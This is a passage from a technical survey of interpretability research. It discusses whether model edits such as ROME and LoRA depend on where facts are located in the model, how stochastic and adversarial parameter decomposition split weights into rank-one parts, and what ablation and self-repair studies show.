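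With these fixed vectors, location seemed to matter a lot. Wang and Veitch repeated the experiment with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the heads selected by probing did much better than the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the method computes its vectors from the same activations it uses to select the heads. For a head with poor probing accuracy, the vector may be a poor estimate, and a better vector in the same head might work.

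They therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They arranged the data as pairs of a true and a false answer to the same question, and trained the model to make the true answer more likely relative to the false one. Only a rank-one LoRA change to each layer's attention output matrix was trainable. Normally, the write direction of such a change belongs to the layer as a whole and can't be assigned to individual heads. Wang and Veitch rewrote it as W_O b, where W_O is the layer's attention output matrix and b contains a separate block of numbers for each head. The change then adds

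(a·o) × (sum over the chosen heads of W_h b_h)

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, a is the read direction, W_h is the part of W_O that belongs to head h, and b_h is that head's block of b. Setting b_h to zero for every other head confines the edit to the chosen ones.

The researchers scored the results by multiplying the truthfulness of the generated answers by their informativeness, so that a model couldn't do well by giving noncommittal answers. The best edits at the 16 probed heads were about as good as training all the heads, but the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. The researchers then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Edits at five of these heads, none of which had high probing accuracy, also matched the results of training all the heads.

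The single-head result is slightly less striking than it sounds, because the restriction applies only to the write direction. The read direction a can still use the outputs of every head in the layer to set the strength of the edit. Truthfulness is also much broader than a single fact, and a model can become more truthful in many ways, perhaps just by answering more cautiously. We can't infer from these results that five in 24 random locations would work equally well for editing a single fact, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris.

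The experiment does show that a comparison with random locations can mislead if the edits are weak. Edits at the probed heads worked better than edits at random locations when the researchers used fixed vectors, but this advantage mostly disappeared when they optimized the edits. The optimized edits at the probed heads were still somewhat better at raising the probability of true answers in a multiple-choice test. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter for what the model "knows" but not for what it generates, though they don't regard the remaining advantage as rigorous evidence of localization.

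### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location does matter, but that causal tracing finds the wrong location. Tracing identifies components by their effect on the final answer, so it may favour components that extract a fact from the residual stream and prepare it for output over the earlier ones that put it there. The researchers edited the earlier components, which they call the fact-lookup mechanism.

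To find this mechanism, they trained probes on the activations after each layer to predict whether each of 1,567 athletes plays basketball, baseball or American football. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the place where the models look up the sport. The objects in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so they first found the attention heads and MLPs with the largest direct effect on the answer, and then the MLPs that affected the answer most through those components.

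They then fine-tuned only the selected components to replace the correct sports of 16 or 64 athletes with incorrect ones, while training the model to preserve other facts and ordinary text. The sets from fact lookup, causal tracing and random selection had the same number of parameters. On the prompt used for training, all the edits worked about equally well, as the existence argument would lead us to expect. The differences appeared in two harder tests:

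- In multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, edits to the fact-lookup layers beat all the others by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport.
- In a relearning test, the researchers retrained the edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits to traced components, but only about 20% after edits to fact-lookup layers.

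Probes detected the original sport in the early layers almost perfectly after edits to traced components. They detected it least often after edits to the fact-lookup layers.

In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player without supplying a new answer. The numbers below are accuracies in per cent. Lower is better in the "trained prompt" and "multiple choice" columns, and higher is better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

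| Components trained | Trained prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the components picked by attribution patching gives a perfect score on the trained prompt, but the model still names the correct sport for most players when the question has a different format. This is consistent with the edit blocking one route to the answer and leaving the fact intact. However, training the whole model did almost as well as training the fact-lookup layers, so the table is stronger evidence against training the traced components than for the benefits of precise localization.

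Other results are also mixed. In the relearning test, fact-lookup edits did best, but training the whole model, all MLPs or randomly chosen components was competitive. When the task was to make the model associate every player of one sport with golf, most choices of components worked about equally well. On CounterFact, fact-lookup edits did best on multiple-choice questions, but relearning recovered no more than 7% of the facts whichever components were edited, so that test did not distinguish the methods. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned entire matrices, so their results don't show whether a rank-one edit to the same layers would have these advantages.

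Their explanation also fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For one CounterFact task, attribution patching chose components containing 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the fact-lookup MLPs. The figures for causal tracing were 30% and 36% respectively, so it did not favour the extraction MLPs.

### When location matters

The best layer depends on what we want an edit to achieve. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* measured how much an edit disturbs other knowledge about the subject. It sampled text from the original model after prompts such as "The Space Needle is a", then checked how much less probability the edited model assigned to that text. Later layers generally did better on this measure, mostly the opposite of the pattern for the other scores. Adding the measure to the overall score made the differences between layers smaller and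 moved the best results towards the middle of the model. These differences indicate how suitable a layer is for a new fact, not whether it held the old one.

The location of the old fact should matter most when the aim is to remove it. An edit that merely outweighs "Seattle" leaves the original contribution in the residual stream, so a different kind of question or a little retraining may bring back the old answer. To prevent this, the edit has to change the weights that supply that answer, or at least block every route from them to the output. Removal should therefore be judged by whether the old fact can still be recovered, rather than by whether the model gives the new answer. The Fact Erasure experiments did not test for recovery.

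Even by this criterion, early layers have an advantage unrelated to storage. An edit at layer 3 can affect every layer above it, but an edit at layer 20 cannot change the activations at layer 5, so a probe there will find the old sport no matter where the model stored it. The fact-lookup layers that Guo and colleagues used for the athletes are all near the bottom of the model, so some of their success may come from being early. Edits to randomly chosen MLP layers were less robust in the multiple-choice tests, but a random selection would usually include many later layers. A fairer control would use early MLP layers that play no part in looking up the sport, but there are few of these because lookup is spread over layers 2 to 8.

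## What are the rank-one subcomponents of stochastic parameter decomposition, and how are they found?

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits a model's trained weight matrices into sums of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, without changing the model, whereas ROME changes the model by adding a rank-one matrix that the editor calculates. A matrix alone doesn't determine which split to use, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, look for one in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any given input.

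This criterion assumes that a network has separable parts and uses only some of them on each input, rather than using all its weights equally. If a model has one mechanism for locating landmarks and another for closing brackets, it shouldn't need the bracket mechanism to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of". We could then remove that mechanism's weights for this one prompt without changing the answer.

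### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

SPD replaced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which pursued the same goal with much larger components. Each APD component was a complete set of weights for the whole network, and the components had to add up to the original weights. A component could therefore span several layers and have any rank, although training penalized high rank. APD's drawback was its memory use, since a thousand components took up a thousand times as much space as the model. SPD's subcomponents are rank-one matrices, which need far less memory. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 entries contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a subcomponent of it needs only 3,840, one for each entry of its two vectors.

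APD had two other weaknesses. It kept a fixed number of components for each input, and the user had to choose that number in advance. It also estimated each component's importance from gradients, which can poorly predict the effect of removing the whole component.

SPD writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ,

where v is the read direction of a subcomponent and u its write direction. The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the rank of the matrix. This matters because a matrix in a layer with superposition may contain more mechanisms than its rank.

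### One training step

Training adjusts each subcomponent's read and write directions, along with a small network that predicts the subcomponent's causal importance g for an input x. A g of 0 means the network predicts that we could remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output on x, and a g of 1 means it predicts that the subcomponent must stay intact. The network's only input is the dot product of the matrix's input with the subcomponent's read direction.

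To test these predictions, the procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. One with importance 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full, and one with importance 0.2 at any strength from 0.2 upwards. The masked matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ.

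The model processes x once with its original weights and once with the masked ones. Three losses then determine how the subcomponents and importance networks should change:

- Faithfulness = (1/N) × the sum of (W_ij − [Σ u_c v_cᵀ]_ij)² over all entries of all matrices, where N is the number of parameters.
- Reconstruction = D(f(x | W′), f(x | W)), where f is the model's output and D measures how far apart two outputs are. For language models, D is usually the KL divergence.
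- Minimality = the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive exponent.

SPD adds a version of the reconstruction loss that masks one matrix at a time, because masking them all at once gives a noisy signal. Gradient descent reduces a weighted sum of all these losses.

Training with both losses lowers each importance until removing more of the subcomponent would noticeably change the output. Without the minimality loss, the importance networks could output 1 for everything, and no mask would remove anything. The reconstruction loss keeps the minimality loss from driving every importance to 0. The minimality loss also discourages needless splitting. Dividing a needed subcomponent into two identical halves would double its contribution to that loss from 1 to 2, because both halves would be necessary.

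### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew or could predict. One of them squeezes five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W has two rows and five columns. Features are rarely present, and each uses only its own column of W, so the correct decomposition is five rank-one matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five matched the columns almost perfectly, and the other 15 shrank to nearly nothing. The five matching subcomponents averaged 99.3% of the length of the true columns, compared with about 90% for APD. SPD also recovered all the columns in a version with 40 features and ten dimensions. In both networks, SPD identified more mechanisms than the rank of the matrix.

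The researchers then inserted an identity matrix between the two steps of the network. SPD split it into two subcomponents, as expected for a rank-two matrix. But the network needs both on almost every input, so SPD's criterion doesn't distinguish between possible pairs, and only the sum of the two subcomponents describes what the network does.

A third network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 hidden units. SPD split its up-projection into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, and its down-projection into 50 that the network needs together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret those 50 as a single mechanism of rank 50. APD had instead split the down-projection into about 100 components, which they attribute to a bad choice for the number of active components. SPD also split it into roughly one piece per input when the minimality loss was weighted more heavily. Bushnaq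 and colleagues didn't know the correct decomposition of the down-projection in advance, so this result tests SPD less directly than the five-feature network does.

SPD gave similar results when the researchers spread the hidden units over two or three layers, although they varied with the random starting point. All these networks were tiny, and their inputs were designed to consist of separate features. Natural language provides no list of features to check SPD's results against.

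### Removable in any combination

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) develop SPD into adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and apply it to a language model. They also explain why keeping the needed parts of a network and removing all the others at once isn't enough.

The counterexample is a lookup table. For every training input, it has a component that gives the correct output when used alone, with importance 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One last component, with importance 0 everywhere, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition is perfectly faithful and needs only one component per input, but it reveals nothing about how the model works because we could construct it from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

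A small version shows what goes wrong. Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The outer product of each input with itself returns that input correctly:

```
part for (1, 0)     part for (0.6, 0.8)     remainder
[1  0]              [0.36  0.48]            [-0.36  -0.48]
[0  0]              [0.48  0.64]            [-0.48   0.36]
```

Now consider the input (1, 0), for which only the part on the left is supposed to matter:

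| Parts present | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Its own part | (1, 0) |
| Its own part and the part for (0.6, 0.8) | (1.36, 0.48) |
| All three | (1, 0) |

The output is correct when the two supposedly unneeded parts are both absent or both present, but wrong when only one is present. SPD and VPD expose this problem because they vary the masks separately.

The requirement also lets us combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's behaviour on one prompt, and a different set explains its behaviour on another. If unneeded subcomponents are harmless in any combination, a model that keeps both sets should still behave correctly on both prompts. Without that guarantee, accurate explanations of each prompt might not combine into an accurate explanation of the model.

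### Worst-case masks and the residual

Random masks can easily miss a harmful combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 subcomponents judged unneeded each shift the correct answer's score by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Under random masks these shifts mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. But a mask that keeps all the downward shifts and removes all the upward ones lowers the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on random masks could do worse than random guessing under the worst masks.

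VPD therefore keeps the random masks and adds adversarial ones. It uses gradient ascent to find values of r that maximize the reconstruction error, then trains the subcomponents to reconstruct the output under those masks as well. The adversarial masks can alter only the parts of the model that the importance network has marked as removable.

A search that chose masks separately for each input would be too strict. In a layer with superposition, inactive mechanisms each add a little interference, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. The search could line up all the interference in one direction, and a good decomposition would then fail. When evaluating VPD, the researchers therefore require the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that the search has to find flaws that affect many texts. This would take a lot of compute in training, so there they carry the values of r over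 from one batch to the next and improve them by three steps each time.

VPD also handles faithfulness differently. For each matrix, it defines a residual component

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ),

so the subcomponents and the residual always add up exactly to W. The residual can have any rank and could otherwise hide much of the model's computation. To prevent this, VPD sets its importance to 0 on every input and masks it like any other unneeded part. A further loss keeps its entries small.

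VPD's importance network is also much larger than SPD's. It is a transformer that receives the inputs of all the decomposed matrices at every position, including later positions that the language model can't access. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it was used to study. A network this large might make a poor decomposition look good. The lookup table, for example, would need a network that can identify every training input. The masks limit this risk, because correct predictions of importance don't help if the parts marked as unneeded still interfere with the output.

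### When rank one is too much or too little

SPD treats a rank-one matrix as simple by definition, but it may not be. Suppose one circuit reads along v_A and is needed only in French text, and another reads along v_B and is needed only in computer code. If both write along u, their sum is

u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u (v_A + v_B)ᵀ,

which also has rank one. The minimality loss gives no reason to separate them, since the model needs one subcomponent on each relevant input either way. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which 64 circuits fall into groups of eight, and each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. They also saw signs of the problem in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the dot product of the input with the read direction was strongly positive or strongly negative.

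VPD therefore adds a penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often. Let s be the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all positions in a batch. The two penalties for that subcomponent, apart from a constant factor, are

minimality = s and frequency = s · log₂(1 + s).

Suppose a merged subcomponent has importance 1 at eight positions, and its two halves would each have importance 1 at four. The minimality penalty is 8 in both cases. The frequency penalty is 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4 for the merged version and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6 for the separate halves, so training now favours splitting the subcomponent.

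The researchers chose this formula largely by trial and error. They partly justify it with an argument from information theory: errors in a frequently needed subcomponent do more damage, so a useful description has to specify that subcomponent more precisely. But they acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so the rank limit and the frequency penalty both serve as proxies, and others might work better.

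A mechanism can also need more than one rank-one matrix, as with the identity matrix and the mechanism of rank 50. It may span several layers, whereas each subcomponent belongs to one matrix. SPD and VPD are therefore supposed to end by grouping subcomponents into parameter components. In the toy networks, the groups were obvious from which subcomponents the network needed together. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues merged subcomponents step by step to shorten the overall description, based on how often the model needed them at the same position.

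This grouping is the least developed part of the method. It misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, such as the query and key subcomponents of an attention pattern that connects two words. The researchers did not tune the setting that controls group size very carefully, and they seldom used the groups in their analysis because most subcomponents seemed interpretable on their own. Grouping after training also makes the adversarial test stricter than necessary, since the search may remove one half of a mechanism and keep the other.

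### A language model in 38,912 pieces

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to token scores. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were alive at the end of training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of them at each position, or 2.1% of those alive and between eight and nine per matrix.

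Although the method allows more subcomponents than the rank of a matrix, it ended with fewer. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432. If they all had full rank, 9,972 rank-one matrices could not reproduce them exactly. The second layer's query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, had only 15 live subcomponents. If the decomposition is right, much of what is in these matrices hardly affects the model's output on any input.

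The live subcomponents of that layer often have recognizable roles. One in the key matrix is active on the word "it", and another on line breaks and the ends of texts. Others are much more general. One query subcomponent was important at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together they directed attention to the most recent tokens in several attention heads. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others had very little effect.

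The researchers ran the model with different masks, leaving out the residual, to find out how much of the model's ability the decomposition captures. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The last column compares this loss with the original model's loss during training, so 10% means the masked model predicts as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| Masks | Loss | Training recovered (%) |
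|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The percentages look worse than the losses because models improve slowly late in training. With only the needed subcomponents, about 205 per position, the loss rises by 0.23. This is a fairly small increase for such a drastic reduction, but it also shows that the predicted importances aren't quite right. The model does better with the removed subcomponents at random strengths than without them, but if they were unneeded, it would do equally well either way.

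The adversarial test gives a less favourable result. The more steps the search takes, the worse the masks it finds:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, assuming natural logarithms. After 160 steps, removing parts that the decomposition marks as unneeded leaves the model far worse than uniform guessing. Some of this may be harmless interference that a sufficiently precise search can exploit, but the researchers think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people would realistically make, on the inputs they care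 about.

There is better evidence that VPD does not simply create as many subcomponents as it is allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 remained alive, by a slightly different count. In transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using many rarely active units, the number of live units grew almost in proportion to the number available. Transcoders tend to divide broad features into narrower ones as they grow. VPD's stable count would be hard to explain if the subcomponents merely memorized the training text, though it doesn't prove that each subcomponent is a real mechanism.

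VPD also predicted text better than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although VPD's results depended less on the choice of objective.

### Grounding components in activations

VPD's main test was on a model with only four layers. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the method works poorly in larger models because its training signal for each matrix comes mainly from the model's final output, many layers later. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), compares outputs at the matrix itself and uses the model's activations to narrow the possible decompositions.

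ASPD builds on the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned feature directions. It pairs every feature of the residual stream with one rank-one component of the weight matrix. When the feature is active at a position, so is the component, and otherwise the component contributes nothing. If x is the input to W and s_c is 1 or 0 depending on whether feature c is active, the components must reproduce the output of W:

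Wx ≈ Σ_c s_c (v_c·x) u_c.

The features must also reconstruct the residual stream. Training minimizes the squared errors of both approximations while limiting active features to an average of 32 per position.

The researchers compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models: an MLP up-projection in GPT-2 small, an MLP down-projection in Gemma 2 2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen3 8B. They also tested a transcoder adapted to a single matrix, and VPD with an additional loss for errors at the matrix's own output. To measure how coherent the components are, they gave a language model four passages that activated one component and one passage that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They also measured how much the sets of tokens that activate different components overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets).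 Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, followed by the overlap.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68 / 0.01 | 62 / 0.03 | 57 / 0.03 |
| Adapted transcoder | 54 / 0.00 | 29 / 0.10 | 60 / 0.05 |
| VPD | 37 / 0.01 | 20 / 0.44 | 22 / 0.18 |
| VPD with local loss | 43 / 0.00 | 25 / 0.14 | 24 / 0.24 |

In the two larger models, VPD's components were at most barely more coherent than chance. Another test used a separately trained sparse autoencoder to judge whether what a component writes has the same meaning as the contexts that activate it. ASPD beat VPD on this test in all three models, and edits that removed ASPD's components were also more selective.

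VPD may have been at some disadvantage because Cao and colleagues used the same weight for the minimality loss in all three models, and VPD's developers say this weight usually needs tuning for each new model. But the version with a local loss adjusted its sparsity automatically and still did little better than chance in the larger models, so poor tuning of sparsity probably isn't the whole explanation. That version's small improvement also suggests that most of ASPD's advantage doesn't come from the local loss alone.

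ASPD's scores measure something narrower than what VPD is meant to achieve. Its components switch on and off with features that the training has made sparse, so they would be expected to be active in coherent sets of passages. ASPD also drops the requirements that the components add up to the weight matrix and that unneeded ones be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding losses for these requirements to VPD and to the adapted transcoder, found that they had mixed or harmful effects on their measures, and left them out of ASPD. Its components therefore imitate what the matrix does to typical inputs, but they need not be parts of the matrix. The training also doesn't directly prevent a milder form of the lookup table, in which separate components handle different contexts even though the model uses one mechanism for all of them.

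## Does the success of rank-one edits support splitting weights into rank-one parts?

ROME's weight change and SPD's subcomponents are all outer products of a read direction and a write direction. Meng and colleagues hold that memories are rank-one slices of the weights, not individual neurons, and report that their edits confirm this. If so, a trained MLP matrix is already a sum of outer products, each storing a fact, and a decomposition only has to find them.

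ROME's scores on paraphrases and neighbours suggest that many subjects have a read direction that distinguishes them from others, which is one condition for splitting weights into rank-one parts. But ROME calculates this direction from the keys alone, so its existence doesn't show that the trained matrix uses it.

### One edit and two decompositions

The two-key example from the derivation of ROME makes this gap concrete. It is only an illustration, since a 2 × 2 matrix can't stand in for a language model. W is the identity matrix, the keys are a = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0), and ROME moves b's value from (1, 0) to (1, 2) by adding the outer product of (0, 2) and (1, −1). Now split the identity matrix as follows:

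```
[1  0]     [1]               [1]
[0  1]  =  [1] × [0  1]   +  [0] × [1  -1]
```

The left-hand part returns a's value, the right-hand part returns b's value, and each gives zero for the other input. ROME's edit has the same read direction as the right-hand part, so adding it changes only that part's write direction, from (1, 0) to (1, 2). In this split, the edit looks exactly like replacing one stored memory with another.

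But the identity matrix is also the sum of its projections onto the two axes, the outer product of (1, 0) with itself and that of (0, 1) with itself. The same edit now looks different:

| Split | Parts needed for a | Parts needed for b | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By key | 1 | 1 | One write direction, to (1, 2) |
| By axis | 2 | 1 | Both write directions, to (1, 2) and (0, −1) |

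The edited matrix is the same in both rows, so the edit works equally well with either split, and its success gives no reason to prefer the split by key. SPD's requirement that as few parts as possible be active on each input does favour that split, but that requirement is unrelated to editing.

Every matrix of rank two or more has this freedom. If the columns of U are the write directions and the columns of V the read directions, then W = UVᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

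UVᵀ = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ),

so the columns of UM and the rows of M⁻¹Vᵀ form another exact split. In a matrix of rank 768, this leaves 589,056 numbers free, even if we discount choices that merely rescale the parts. The blogger guydar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, a post of untested ideas, remarks in the same spirit that requiring the parts to add up to the original matrix is not a strong constraint by itself. An edit can't narrow the choice either, because its effect depends only on the sum.

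We also learn little about W from the match between ROME's edit and the split by key. If we multiply both write directions by any other 2 × 2 matrix, the same two read directions split that matrix into one part for each key. ROME would still edit b through (1, −1), because that direction is at right angles to a. The match would hold even for a matrix of random numbers, so it comes from the geometry of the keys and not from anything that training stored.

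### A third key

The weights can always be split into one part per key when the keys are linearly independent, but keys can't be independent when they outnumber the dimensions, as they do in a real layer. With c = (0, 1) as a third key, ROME adds [[0, 0], [2, −1]], which disturbs the outputs for both a and c.

No decomposition can give each of the three keys a part of its own. In two dimensions, a read direction can be at right angles to only one of them, so every part responds to at least two. Since the identity matrix needs at least two parts, the three keys must use at least four parts between them, counting a part once for each key that needs it. Three different splits reach this minimum:

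| Read directions | Parts needed for a | Parts needed for b | Parts needed for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the keys are equally common, these splits all have the same minimality loss. They also have the same frequency penalty in VPD, because every part in the table responds to exactly two keys. If c is the rarest key, the top row has the lowest loss, because it uses two parts only for the key that occurs least often. The parts therefore depend on how often each input occurs in the data as well as on the weights.

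ROME's read direction here is (2, −1), which none of the three splits contains. If c occurs ε times as often as the other keys, the read direction is (1 + ε, −1), which moves gradually from (1, −1) towards (2, −1) as c becomes more common. The sparsest split keeps (1, −1) for as long as c is the rarest key. ROME spreads an unavoidable error over the existing keys, whereas a sparse decomposition uses extra parts for some keys. We therefore shouldn't expect ROME's updates to line up with subcomponents in a crowded layer, even if the subcomponents are correct.

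The edit may not appear as a separate part afterwards, either. In this example, the edited matrix [[1, 0], [2, 0]] is the outer product of (1, 2) and (1, 0), so decomposing it would give one part that returns (1, 2) for both a and b.

We get the count of four by comparing the outputs of W itself. SPD compares the outputs of the whole network, where a later nonlinearity may discard small errors. This is how SPD could find five mechanisms in a network with a two-dimensional bottleneck. A real model might need fewer active parts than the geometry of one matrix suggests, but we can't tell whether it does by editing that matrix.

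### What an edit leaves in the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* that a single edit can be conspicuous in a weight matrix. They wanted to detect malicious edits, so they made 100 successful CounterFact edits for each of 31 relations, one fact at a time, and examined the resulting matrices. If trained facts were outer products like the ones ROME adds, a matrix would already hold thousands of them, and adding one more should hardly change how it looks.

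Every row of a rank-one update is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the multipliers had the same sign, so the edit pushed most rows in the same direction. The average cosine similarity between rows, which measures how closely their directions match, rose by more than 175 times its original value for one relation in GPT-2 XL and by more than 25 times for one in GPT-J. This made the edited matrix easy to distinguish from every unedited one. In Llama 3 8B, the signs were evenly balanced and the similarity did not rise significantly.

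Youssef and colleagues also tried to undo the edits without knowing which fact had changed, by removing the outer products with the largest singular values from the edited matrix. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the model returned to its original answer.

| Outer products removed | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 87.1 | 32.3 | 5.5 |
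| 5 | 91.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 |
| 15 | 93.9 | 78.7 | 80.0 |

In GPT-2 XL, a single edit is usually large enough to dominate the strongest direction in the whole matrix. An ordinary fact could not do this in a matrix that holds many facts. The edit is less prominent in Llama 3, but it can still be read from the matrix. The researchers trained another layer to identify the new object from the edited matrix alone, without any prompt about the subject, and it succeeded for more than 97% of the edits in Llama 3 and 99% in the two GPT models. They think this worked mainly because the edited matrix gives the new object an unusually high probability.

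ROME's update is therefore a poor example of how training stores a fact, at least in the GPT models. Trained facts could still be much smaller outer products. An edit to a single layer has to outweigh the old answer by itself, whereas several layers may supply a trained fact together, so we would expect the edit to be larger even if both had the same form.

### Editing through a subcomponent

A decomposition offers another kind of edit, in which we change one of its subcomponents instead of adding a new outer product. Suppose u is the subcomponent's write direction, r its read direction, k the key for the Space Needle, and v* a value that makes the model answer "Paris". If we replace u with

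u′ = u + (v* − Wk) / (r·k),

the whole matrix returns v* for k. The only requirement is that r·k is not zero. Nearly every rank-one part of nearly every split satisfies it, so the edit can succeed through a part that has no special connection with the Space Needle.

In the two-key example, we can edit b through the part that projects onto the horizontal axis. Changing that part's write direction from (1, 0) to (1, 2) gives the intended output for b, (1, 2). But it also changes the output for a from (1, 1) to (1, 3), because a uses that part too. Editing through the part that belongs to b would leave the output for a unchanged. Getting the intended output for b therefore does not show whether a split is good, though the edit's effects on other outputs may.

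Even a small off-target effect is ambiguous evidence for a decomposition, since ROME achieves one without decomposing the weights. Edits through the decomposition's subcomponents would support it only if they did better than edits through other rank-one parts that respond equally strongly to the same key, such as the matrix's singular directions or parts from a random split. Comparing these edits with ROME would also show whether the decomposition found a better read direction than the one ROME computes using the covariance of the keys. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers chose the subcomponent before seeing how well each candidate could be edited.

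### Ablation and self-repair

Removing a part tests more directly than editing it whether the trained model uses it. We can write a new fact into a matrix of zeros, but removing that matrix would have no effect. SPD and VPD remove parts during training, which provides evidence about the original model that successful edits don't. However, later layers can change their outputs after a removal, which makes its effect hard to interpret.

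McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this for factual recall in *The Hydra Effect*. Using 1,209 CounterFact prompts and a 7-billion-parameter language model, they replaced one layer's output at the final token with its output on other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring answer, with its total effect, which is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output and the rest of the network responds.

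The total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore caution against inferring that a component is unimportant because removing it does little damage.

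Researchers call this self-repair, and it isn't limited to factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

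Some of the repair happens even if no other component takes over. Before a transformer predicts a token, it rescales the final residual stream vector to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shorten that vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair, and they doubt that the rest has a single explanation.

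Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one nevertheless. In their view, the later components do not switch on when something is missing. They already oppose the earlier component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. To test this, they studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, and varied the signal of these neurons gradually instead of deleting it. If λ is the strength of the signal, the proposed law for a later component is

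contribution = own contribution + γλ.

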